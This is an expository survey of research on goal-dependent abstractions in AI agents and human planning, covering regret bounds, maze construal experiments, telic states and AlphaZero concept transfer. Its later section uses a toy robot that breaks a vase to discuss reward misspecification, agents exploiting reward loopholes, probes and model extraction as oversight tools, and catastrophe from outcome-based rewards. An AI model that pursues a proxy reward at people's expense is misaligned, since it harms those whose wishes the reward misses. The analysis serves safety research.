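Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent that backs the wrong side a tenth of the time has a regret of about 9%. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the same habit costs only about 0.4%. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually gets the clear cases right, but says little about close calls. This is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and $N$ the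 number of attempts, one form of the bound on the average error is

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{N}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the first two terms add up to about 0.05. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second. Under the worst-case assumption of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, the error disappears entirely as the goals get longer.

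For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets about future observations, such as whether the robot will see a clean dish if it walks twice. Bets at even odds aren't enough to recover the probabilities, because an agent backs the same side whether the chance is 0.7 or 0.9. As with the vase and the dirty camera, the solution is to compare each event with a range of known probabilities, called thresholds. With ten evenly spaced thresholds and no regret, the typical error (the root mean square) is at most 0.05. An average regret of 2% raises this limit to about 0.21, so recovery requires a very good agent.

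The same reasoning shows what an agent has to remember. Suppose the robot is in the hall and can't see the kitchen. If it washed the dish before leaving, it should bet that the dish is clean, and otherwise it should bet that it's dirty. A robot whose memory merges these two histories has to bet the same way in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. If its memory merges such histories in 10% of cases, and the right bet would win at least 90% of the time, its average regret is at least 4.4%.

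Nayebi derives a convergence result from this. Suppose two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than those tasks require. Then they must divide histories into the same classes, even if they label the classes differently.

This result gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, but only for agents that share a task family. It also depends heavily on the assumption about memory. Low regret forces each agent to make every distinction that the tasks clearly reward, and the assumption rules out any others, so the agents must all make the same distinctions. Real networks may well violate the assumption by keeping distinctions they don't need.

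### Complete relative to what?

All these theorems define goals over a given set of states or observations. Suppose the owner gives the robot every possible goal about the room and the dish, but none about the vase. The room and the dish change in the same way whether the vase is whole or broken, so a robot can be optimal at all these goals without information about the vase. The theorem of Richens and colleagues then applies to a smaller version of the house with four states. The robot must know that walking succeeds 80% of the time and rushing always succeeds, but it need not know that rushing breaks the vase.

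An experimenter who used only goals of this kind would recover an accurate model of the house, but nothing in the model would show that it left out a vase. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this type can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

The agent also needn't make the distinctions that people make. A task family forces it to model only what affects success at those tasks, which may or may not include the things people care about. If its tasks depended on the pattern of cracks in the vase's glaze, it would have to model the cracks, even if everyone else in the house ignored them.

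In large environments, no practical set of tasks could test every possible transition. Even a million states allow a trillion transitions for each action. An agent may generalise from a small fraction of these because the world has structure, but it can generalise wrongly without performing worse on the tasks used to test it.

Even a complete table of transition probabilities can leave out causal relations. When the robot rushes, it changes rooms and the vase breaks in the same step, and the table doesn't show whether one of these events causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal at all the goals they consider without knowing this. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent does need to know such causal relations if it has to cope with enough changes to the environment itself.

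### Frogs, salt and accurate perception

The same disagreement exists in the study of perception. In his interface theory of perception, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favours perceptions that track usefulness rather than reality. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder but be stored in different places on the disk.

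*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a frog whose eggs do best in moderately salty pools. If a very fresh pool and a very salty one are equally bad for the eggs, the frog gains nothing by telling them apart, so evolution should favour frogs that perceive both as bad. In reinforcement learning terms, the frog merges states that have the same value under its one reward.

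Hoffman and colleagues supported the theory with simulated evolution. Each agent started with a random rule for turning resources into perceptions, and used it to choose which resources to collect. Agents that collected the most were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring combined the rules of two parents, with occasional mutations. Over many generations, agents that perceived only usefulness came to dominate, and those that perceived accurately nearly died out.

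Berke and colleagues object that these simulations gave the agents only one goal. A frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Suppose there are eight levels of salt, with these values:

| Level of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for eggs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value for larvae | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

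A frog that can have only four different perceptions could merge levels with the same value for eggs: 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6, and 4 with 5. It would then always find a pool worth 3 for its eggs. But each of these pairs has an average value of 3.5 for larvae, so its perception would not help it find food. A frog that merged neighbouring levels instead (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) would do slightly worse for its eggs, averaging 2.5, but much better for food, averaging 6.5.

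A defender of the interface theory could reply that the frog should perceive the combined value of each pool. Berke and colleagues answer that what matters is how useful the pool is when the frog has to act. In the table, the combined value is 7 at each of the four lowest levels, so a frog that perceived only this total couldn't tell the best pool for food from one of the best for eggs.

However, two goals alone don't force the frog to perceive salt accurately. If every pool were within reach, it could do perfectly well by recognising only level 1 and the two middle levels. Adding goals that favoured other levels would make such shortcuts less and less effective.

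Berke and colleagues tested this with their own evolutionary simulations, varying the number of independent goals. Selection still depended only on how useful an agent's perceptions were, not how accurate. As the number of goals increased, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving reality disappeared, because the most useful perceptions were also accurate.

This happens only if the goals are independent. A second goal that ranked the pools in the same way as the first would add no pressure towards accuracy. Goals that depended only on salt, however many there were, would give the frog no reason to perceive the colour of the water.

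The argument also assumes that perception can't change to suit the current goal. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to people who know they are equal. A stick also looks much the same whether someone thinks of it as firewood or as a weapon. If a frog could see pools one way when it was hungry and another way when it was ready to lay eggs, each way of seeing could be tuned to a single goal, and neither would have to be accurate.

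## How people simplify problems to suit their goals

Like the frog, people may be unable to change how they see, but they can choose which parts of what they see to think about. To plan, a person forms a simplified version of the problem, which psychologists call a construal.

If people construe the same situation differently when they have different goals, there is no single human view to compare an artificial agent's abstractions with. This makes it harder to judge those abstractions by how people divide up the world, which is the obvious standard. One reason to use that standard is the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which any capable learner would find roughly the concepts people use every day.

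### Paying for each detail

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) propose a theory called value-guided construal, in which people choose construals (simplified representations of a problem) by weighing usefulness against mental effort. In their example, a person in a living room who thinks only about the coffee table may plan to drag it backwards and then trip over the couch.

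Formally, the real problem is an MDP, and the person knows $N$ cause-effect relationships $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$, such as "the couch stops you". A construal $c$ is a subset of these. To get the transition probabilities of the simplified problem, one multiplies the chosen relationships together and divides by a number $Z(s, a)$ that makes the results add up to 1:

$$T_c(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{Z(s, a)} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s' \mid s, a)$$

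The states, the actions and the goal stay as they were, so a construal is more like an inaccurate world model than a map that merges states. Let $\pi_c$ be the best plan for the simplified problem. The value of representation is then

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is what the plan earns in the real problem and $|c|$ is the number of relationships in the construal. The first term is the usual test of an abstraction, and the second charges 1 for each detail held in mind.

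In the house, leaving out the fact that rushing breaks the vase saves 1. The robot loses no reward by this under the dish reward, but under the vase reward it has to pick its actions at random and earns 2.5 on average instead of 10, so it loses much more than it saves.

A small maze works the same way. Suppose three routes lead to the goal, 6, 8 and 12 steps long. Obstacle A blocks the 6-step route and obstacle B blocks the 12-step route. Each time step carries a penalty of 1 until the person arrives, with a discount factor of 0.99, so someone who walks into an unforeseen obstacle and keeps pushing forever receives a total discounted penalty of 100.

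| Obstacles in mind | Plan | Result in the real maze | Usefulness | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6-step route | Stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | 8-step route | Arrives | −7.7 | −8.7 |
| B | 6-step route | Stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | 8-step route | Arrives | −7.7 | −9.7 |

The best construal includes obstacle A and leaves out obstacle B. The person never goes near A, but has to know about it to avoid the 6-step route. If the goal were elsewhere in the same maze and the shortest route to it ran through B, the person would need to remember B instead.

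Ho and colleagues expect people to miss the best construal sometimes. In their model, the probability of a construal is proportional to $\exp(\text{VOR}(c)/0.1)$, so a construal is about 22,000 times as likely as one whose VOR is lower by 1. They predict how much attention people will give an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

### The maze experiments

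Participants moved a blue circle to a goal on an 11 by 11 grid. Black walls in the middle of the grid formed a cross and stayed the same on every trial. The start, the goal and the blue obstacles, each made of four squares, changed on every trial. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

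Later experiments ruled out other explanations. In one, the obstacles disappeared as soon as participants moved, so they had to plan in advance. Another used mazes with obstacles like A, which matter to the plan but lie far from the best path. Half the participants in that experiment saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was right. In the last two, the obstacles were hidden from the start, and participants uncovered them one at a time with the mouse while they planned.

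The table shows how each measure changed when the predicted probability of an obstacle rose by one standard deviation.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles visible throughout | 161 | Awareness | +0.13 |
| Obstacles hidden during movement | 162 | Awareness | +0.12 |
| Relevant obstacles far from the path | 156 | Awareness | +0.18 |
| | | Confidence in recall | +0.10 |
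| | | Odds of correct recall | × 1.9 |
| Mouse, first set of mazes | 167 | Odds of uncovering the obstacle | × 2.0 |
| | | Time spent on it | +17% |
| Mouse, second set of mazes | 179 | Odds of uncovering the obstacle | × 2.2 |
| | | Time spent on it | +45% |

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues also sorted all 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them a probability above 0.5 and by whether people's average awareness of them was above 0.5. The two groupings agreed well (effect size 0.52, large by the usual convention).

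People might remember an obstacle because it catches the eye or because they steered around it. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the same pictures for the same length of time, but asked them only to press a key if a red dot appeared. Another group moved through the maze without planning, by following a trail of breadcrumbs along a path an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers controlled for both groups' answers. The effect hardly shrank for correct recall but fell to about a third of its earlier size for confidence and awareness, so much of those two results may have little to do with planning.

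The red-dot group is also the closest these experiments come to changing only the goal. Otherwise, the start, goal and obstacles all changed together, so no participant planned for two different goals in the same maze. The experiments show that people pick out what a plan requires, but they don't test the theory's predictions about how the same person would see the same maze with a different destination.

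### Rival explanations

Selective memory could also be a by-product of planning. Someone who searches through promising routes will notice the obstacles on them without choosing a construal. Ho and colleagues built ten alternative predictors to test such ideas. Two came from search algorithms of this kind and two from the successor representation. The other six measured where an obstacle stood and when the person passed it, such as its distance from the start, the goal or the person's path.

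For each of the nine measures, they put all ten other predictors into a statistical model together with value-guided construal. Value-guided construal improved the prediction every time. Removing it worsened the prediction more than removing any other predictor, or all but one, and the best pair of predictors always included it.

For these comparisons, Ho and colleagues used a version of the theory in which people revise their construal as they plan. With its parameters fitted to each measure, this version explained between 30% and 87% of the variation between obstacles. It did best on recall and worst on the time people spent using the mouse to look at an obstacle. These figures are for averages over many people, which are much easier to predict than one person's memory of one maze.

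### Solving the problem before simplifying it

A maze with seven obstacles has 128 construals. To find the best one, Ho and colleagues' program makes a plan for each construal and tests that plan in the full maze. Planning once with all seven obstacles would take far less work. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the calculation as a standard for judging people's construals, without claiming that anyone performs it. It therefore doesn't explain how people arrive at good construals.

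Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, answer that people build the construal while they plan. Their model works like this:

1. Begin with only the circle, the goal and the central cross in mind, and plan a route.
2. Imagine taking the next step, and look at the square it leads to.
3. If an obstacle is there, add it to the construal and plan again from that point.
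4. Forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.
5. Repeat until the imagined circle reaches the goal.

In the three-route maze, the model starts on the 6-step route, hits A, adds it to the construal and switches to the 8-step route. It reaches the best construal after planning only twice, without ever considering B.

The two theories make different predictions when the blocked route and the open one seem equally short, so that chance decides which way the person looks first. Value-guided construal still includes A, because a plan made without it could fail. The just-in-time model includes A only on the runs that start down the blocked route, about half of them.

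The two theories fit Ho and colleagues' recall data about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The gap is larger in the mouse experiments, where the correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 for the just-in-time model and 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model represented fewer obstacles on average, and it gave the best overall trade-off for most assumed penalties on memory and computation. Value-guided construal did better only when computation carried no penalty and memory a small one.

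The sharpest test used a different task. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Then they had to recall where an obstacle had been. Chen and colleagues designed scenes around two kinds of obstacle:

| | Certain to be hit, but the ball ends in the same bucket anyway | Hit about half the time, and changes the bucket if hit |
|---|---|---|
| Value-guided construal | Ignore | Remember well |
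| Just-in-time model | Remember well | Remember moderately |
| People | Remembered well | Remembered moderately |

Across these obstacles, people's recall correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with value-guided construal. Only 50 people took part, but Chen and colleagues had fixed both models' settings using an earlier experiment with 220 people, so neither model was fitted to the new results.

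People in this task remembered an obstacle that made no difference to the answer, because the imagined ball bounced off it. This conflicts with the economical view that people should leave out anything that doesn't affect the outcome. A further experiment suggests that people don't simply store the scene either. Chen and colleagues added a pair of teleporters and swapped the entrance with the exit, which left the picture almost unchanged but sent the ball a different way. People recalled the obstacles on the ball's path 69% of the time, but their recall of the other obstacles was no better than guessing.

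Tests of the just-in-time model have so far used an easy setting. The scenes don't move and everything stays in view, so looking again takes almost no effort. It is also clear from the start which object to follow. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to start with more in mind, such as the landmarks on the way across their home town.

### Where attention falls

People also tend to notice things that are near other things they are looking at. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, *eLife*) reports this pattern in two of Ho and colleagues' datasets and in a new experiment. In the new experiment, 35 people in a laboratory had six seconds to plan each route while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze. An eye tracker confirmed that they mostly kept their eyes there.

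In all three datasets, people who were more aware of an obstacle's nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle, while people who were more aware of the most distant obstacles were less aware of it. Value-guided construal doesn't predict this pattern, which remained after the researchers allowed for the theory's predictions. People's reports also matched the theory better when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right, which fits older findings that people can direct their attention to one half of what they see.

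To capture the effect, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged the predicted probability of each obstacle with those of its neighbours within three squares. If an obstacle had a probability of 0.9 and two neighbours at 0.1 and 0.2, its probability would fall to 0.4 if all three counted equally. This "spotlight" version fitted people's reports better than the original in every dataset. In the new experiment, however, it fitted better only in mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. The original fitted better when the relevant obstacles were all on one side.

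The journal published the reviewers' comments alongside the paper. They raised several objections to the first version:

- The study relied on people's own reports of awareness, which might reflect memory instead of attention.
- It didn't show that awareness made any difference to how well people solved the mazes.
- The researchers had set the width of the spotlight by hand.
- In the spotlight model, the mind seems to work out the ideal construal first and then blur it, which is hard to believe.

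The revised paper answers most of these objections. Awareness of an obstacle correlated at 0.86 with correct recall by other participants and at 0.76 with uncovering it in the mouse task. Fitting the width of the spotlight to each person improved the predictions further. The reviewers were satisfied with the revision, though according to the journal's own assessment, the treatment of attention could still be refined. The last objection remains a limitation of the model. The paper accepts that nobody calculates the ideal construal and suggests combining attention with the just-in-time model.

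The answer to the second objection was surprising, because people solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from value-guided construal. The paper suggests that other influences, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed. Performance also varied little, since participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and close to the shortest path. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if the ideal construal makes planning easier.

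Together, the maze studies support a moderate version of the claim that people simplify problems to suit their goals. A person's goal determines where their planning leads, and that planning largely determines what they remember. They also remember what they happen to try first and what lies next to it.

### When several goals may follow

People solving a maze know their one goal before they start, but someone who expects several goals has more reason to learn how things work. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail people want in that situation in *What Is Worth Representing?*. Seventy participants played alchemists with a set of flasks, each with a temperature, a colour and a weight. Hidden rules determined how a change to one flask affected the others. At each step, participants changed one property of one flask and chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or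 fine detail. At the end of each task, they drew the causal links they had found and then had to reach targets, such as a certain weight for one flask.

People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, though one might expect them to choose fine detail if they wanted the most faithful model. From the first task to the last, medium rose from 35% to 46% and coarse fell from 25% to 17%. Saving effort doesn't explain this, since it should have made coarse detail more popular, and people took about the same time to decide at every level.

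Medium detail was enough to reach the targets, so Dai and colleagues conclude that people aim for a model that lets them achieve their goals rather than one that copies the world. The evidence is suggestive, but fine readings were also noisier, so even someone who cared only about the truth had a reason to avoid them. People who chose medium detail more often did reach more targets, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Individuals did not reliably do better on the tasks where they chose medium detail more often.

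The experiment does show that people who expect different goals don't necessarily build a complete model. This is compatible with the theorems on agents with many goals, which imply an accurate model only for agents that succeed at a wide range of demanding tasks. The experiment's two targets per task are far too few to meet that condition.

### Do goals create the states?

In all these studies, the experimenter's description of the problem comes first, and people then keep part of it. Nadav Amir, Stas Tiomkin and Angela Langdon argue instead, in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), that an agent's goal produces its states, so the agent doesn't start with states and then attach values to them. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together because they serve the same purpose. For example,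 a thirsty person calls many different things cups because one can drink from all of them.

Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, give the formal version. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, $h = o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_n, a_n$. Each way of behaving makes some experiences likelier than others, and so gives a probability distribution over them. A goal $g$ is a preference between such distributions, and $A \succeq_g B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$. Two distributions are equivalent when each is at least as good as the other:

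$$A \sim_g B \iff A \succeq_g B \ \text{ and } \ B \succeq_g A$$

A telic state, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is a class of equivalent distributions. With $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ for the set of all distributions over experiences, the goal's state representation is the set of these classes,

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

Suppose six routes lead from your home to the park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, they split into the routes that pass a café and those that don't.

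The preference can be as simple as wanting a higher chance of some outcome, such as reaching the exit of a maze. Exactly equal chances are rare, so Amir and colleagues let an agent treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances differ by at most $\epsilon$. Taken literally, this rule doesn't divide distributions into classes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, chances of 0.50 and 0.58 are equivalent, and so are 0.58 and 0.66, but 0.50 and 0.66 are not. Their worked example avoids this problem by using fixed cut-offs. An agent walks at random along a line for 30 steps and wants to end in one region and not another. It has three telic states: clearly more likely to reach the good region, clearly more likely to reach the bad one, and neither.

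The example also shows why finer states might help an agent. Amir and colleagues limit how far the agent can change its behaviour in one step. When they move the good region further away, no single permitted change takes the agent from the "neither" state to the good one. Their algorithm then adds a state in between, for behaviour that leads part of the way, so the agent can reach the good state in two steps.

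Telic states group whole courses of behaviour by how good they are, whereas the classes in earlier sections, such as those of bisimulation, group situations. A dirty dish with the robot in the hall is one such situation. If the goal is to maximise expected reward, each telic state is the set of behaviours that earn a certain expected reward. That is enough to rank plans, but a robot in the hall also needs to know how the house works to decide whether to wash or rush. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and they leave aside how it learns one. They also take the possible observations and actions as given. So the strong claim, that description and value arise together from the goal, covers only part of what an agent has to represent.

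The experimental support is also thin. Amir and colleagues cite findings that maps of space in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, change with an animal's goal. They also make predictions, which they call speculative. One is that the brain will represent the motivational side of two courses of action differently only if it prefers one of them. But a brain that keeps a stable map and highlights the parts it currently needs would also show activity that changes with the goal. An experiment would favour telic states only if it showed that distinctions disappear from the map when no current goal uses them.

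### Passing construals and lasting concepts

Dai and colleagues' theory separates the model a person makes for one task from a library of reusable elements that lasts from task to task. Someone who ignores an obstacle while planning a route, for example, still knows what an obstacle is. Similarly, a child learning to cook might remember that bigger pieces take longer to cook but forget the details of a particular dinner.

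The experiments on people are almost entirely about the temporary model. In Ho and colleagues' mazes, the theory explains how people choose among seven obstacles, but not why they see seven obstacles rather than 28 blue squares. Chen and colleagues also start from a list of objects, and Dai and colleagues' participants chose from three given levels of detail. Dai and colleagues studied how a library grows, but only in simulated agents. Choosing elements by how much they extend what an agent can later model and plan helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks. This shows that such a library is useful, but it doesn't show that people build theirs this way.

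These results are consistent with both views. A defender of natural abstractions can accept all the results, since people with different goals may be choosing from the same set of concepts, much as the dish robot and the vase robot both use ordinary variables. A follower of Dharmakīrti can reply that the set itself reflects the goals that people have had over a lifetime, or that their ancestors had, which is close to what the interface theory holds about perception. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to study people who learn the same unfamiliar material for different purposes, over a much longer period than a single maze session, and then test whether they divide it into different objects and kinds.

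People's lasting knowledge is a better standard for judging an agent than their construal at a given moment, which leaves out much that they would consider important a minute later. This omission is harmless because people can usually recover the missing detail by looking again or remembering. If you plan a route to the sink without considering the vase, and someone then asks you to be careful with it, you can change your plan at once. A robot whose encoder represents whole and broken vases identically can't do that, even if its simplified view of the kitchen was the same as yours.

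## When the agent's goal differs from what people want

A robot rewarded only for the dish breaks the vase for a very small gain. Starting in the hall with a dirty dish and a whole vase, it earns 8.1 if it rushes to the kitchen and 7.94 if it tries walking first. Suppose the people in the house value the dish and the vase equally, so their reward is the sum of the two. Rushing is worth 9.1 to them, with 8.1 from the dish and 1 from the single step before the vase breaks. Walking until the robot reaches the kitchen is worth 17.9, with 7.9 from the dish and 10 from the vase.

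So the robot gains about 0.2 by rushing, while people lose 9 because the vase breaks. Rushing would be better for people only if they valued a step with an intact vase at less than about 2% of a step with a clean dish, so they would object even if they cared much less about the vase.

The robot's three classes can't represent this loss. Whether the robot walks or rushes, it moves from the class "dirty, robot in the hall" to the class "dirty, robot in the kitchen", and both classes contain states with whole vases and states with broken ones.

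### Changing the reward is not enough

Suppose the owner notices the broken vases and gives the robot the combined reward, but the robot keeps its three classes. If it weights all states in a class equally, the vase is whole half the time in every class. The vase then adds 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, whatever the robot does:

| Plan | Estimate from the three classes | True value if the vase starts whole |
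|---|---|---|
| Rush, then wash | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| Walk, then wash | 12.9 | 17.9 |

The robot still rushes. A general bound applies to any abstraction whose agent receives a new reward $R'$. If $x$ is the agent's estimate of the new reward for a class $c$, then

$$\max_{s \in c} |x - R'(s)| \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{s \in c} R'(s) - \min_{s \in c} R'(s)\Big)$$

This is because any number is at least half the range away from one end of the range. The same argument works for values. Under the vase reward, each of the three dish classes contains a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, so the robot's estimate for a class is off by at least 5 for one of those two states. More data won't reduce this error, and neither will a larger network that takes the class as its input, because both states give it the same input.

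The bound limits what the agent can estimate, but it doesn't always limit how well the agent can act. The rule "walk in the hall, wash in the kitchen" needs only the three classes, and it is the best rule for the combined reward when the vase starts whole. A robot could find it by trying all 27 deterministic policies on the classes, if the owner replaced the vase after each trial. But these classes rule out other jobs, such as calling the owner when the vase breaks, because within each class the robot must act the same way whether the vase is whole or broken.

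### Not representing the vase and not valuing it

A second robot might represent all eight states and correctly predict that rushing will break the vase. It would still rush, because the dish reward gives the vase no weight. The two robots would behave the same way but need different repairs. Once the reward includes the vase, the second robot can use its existing model to find a better plan, while the first has to learn a new representation from examples of whole and broken vases before it can plan.

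A probe can help to tell the two apart, but it must give the same answer for any two states with the same encoding. If the vase is broken in half the test states that share each encoding, no probe on the encoding can beat 50% accuracy. In a real network, the encodings may differ very slightly, and a probe may pick up a difference that the rest of the network ignores. An earlier layer may also still encode the vase, so researchers should probe several layers before they conclude that the information is gone.

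The second failure seems more likely in broadly trained agents. An agent that succeeds at a wide range of demanding goals must accurately model whatever those goals depend on. Language models learn to predict varied text before they receive any reward, and reinforcement learning seems to change what they produce more than what they represent. The first failure is more plausible in a small network trained on only one reward.

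Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse an extreme case of the second failure, in which the agent knows its environment perfectly. Its designers have a true reward in mind but can give it only an approximation, and the agent picks the policy that scores best on the approximation. Marklund and colleagues compare two points of reference:

- An agent acts without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes, like a robot with an untrained network. It probably falls over, which is useless but harmless.
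- An agent knows the environment and maximises an arbitrary reward. It may rearrange the world to suit a meaningless pattern.

They call an outcome catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between the two. Under their conditions, almost any fixed reward that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. To avoid this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

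Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead. They prove that the right limit prevents catastrophe and also gives valuable results. In the house example, if the owner disables the rush command, the robot walks, and people get 17.9 instead of 9.1. However, the robot is then slower even when no vase is at risk. The drawback is greater for more ambitious systems, because the reason to reward outcomes is to let an agent find methods that people don't know, such as a cure for cancer.

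Their conditions imply that simple or random behaviour is safe, which isn't true in every environment. A robot that acts at random in the house rushes a third of the time and soon breaks the vase. The argument applies best where causing serious harm takes skill. One of their examples is a coding agent for an energy grid, which would need considerable skill just to get a change accepted.

### Can people read an agent's model?

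An owner who could read the robot's model would know which repair it needs. Richens and colleagues' method extracts the model using only an agent's choices, so it works even if a developer keeps the network's weights private. They suggest it as a safety tool because the recovered model becomes more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, where they also expect agents to exploit loopholes in their rewards.

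However, the recovered model covers only the states that the experimenter lists in advance, so it can leave out the vase even if the robot represents it. The method also requires an agent that pursues whatever goals the experimenter sets, and a robot that responds only to the dish reward doesn't do that. Finally, if an agent has learned how the world works but plans badly, the method can miss knowledge that the agent's choices don't reveal but a probe might find.

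Supervised probes need a list too, since someone has to label the examples. Unsupervised methods search the activations for features without labels, but people then have to work out what each feature means.

Chess offers the best evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar abstraction from a machine. McGrath and colleagues had looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ones and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They found the concepts in three steps:

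1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and found a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the preferred line.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves, had to learn from some positions that illustrated the concept and then improve on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
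3. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
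|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, scores rose from 25% to 47%. They rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

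The concepts are also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warn that their description may not capture it. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without seeing names for them.

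The grandmasters and the chess engine in this study had the same goal, which was to win. Once a grandmaster saw how the queen sacrifice turned out, the reason for the earlier bishop move was clear. If the engine had pursued some unknown goal instead, a player could have memorised its moves but could not have judged what they were good for. The study therefore shows that experts can learn a machine's new ways of reaching a shared goal, but it is much weaker evidence that people could understand concepts that serve only a goal they don't share.

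Human concepts can also be hard to find in an agent that shares people's goal. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected six human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers represent chess in an alien way. A simpler explanation, which also applies to the similar decline in AlphaZero, is that the later layers discard information once the network has used it to work out a move.

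Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy for knights on strong squares fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute such drops to memorised patterns in the network, but they had trained the probes on standard positions, so the probes may account for part of the drop.

### When the machine misjudges people

A robot could also try to learn what people want by watching them, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that would explain their behaviour. The usual version assumes that people act almost optimally and take everything into account. But people plan with construals that leave things out, so a robot that makes this assumption can mistake an oversight for a preference.

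Suppose a robot sees its owner rush out of the hall and break the vase. If it assumes that the owner considered everything, it must conclude that the owner doesn't care about the vase. Now suppose it starts out 90% sure that the owner cares, and allows that an owner who cares overlooks the vase a fifth of the time. An owner who doesn't care always rushes. The probability that the owner cares is then

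$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.64$$

If the owner breaks a second vase in the same way, and the lapses are independent, the probability falls to about 0.26.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn the theory of value-guided construal into a method for estimating what a person tends to overlook. In their model, a driver picks a set of objects $C$ to think about with probability

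$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(\text{VOR}(C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

Here $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ (such as patches of ice) in the set, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. The driver then acts as if only the objects in the set were on the road. With $\lambda = -10$ for ice, adding a patch of ice to the set is worthwhile only if it improves the plan by more than 11, because it has to make up for 10 from the bias and 1 from the effort of holding the patch in mind. The method tries different biases and keeps those that make the driver's recorded actions most likely.

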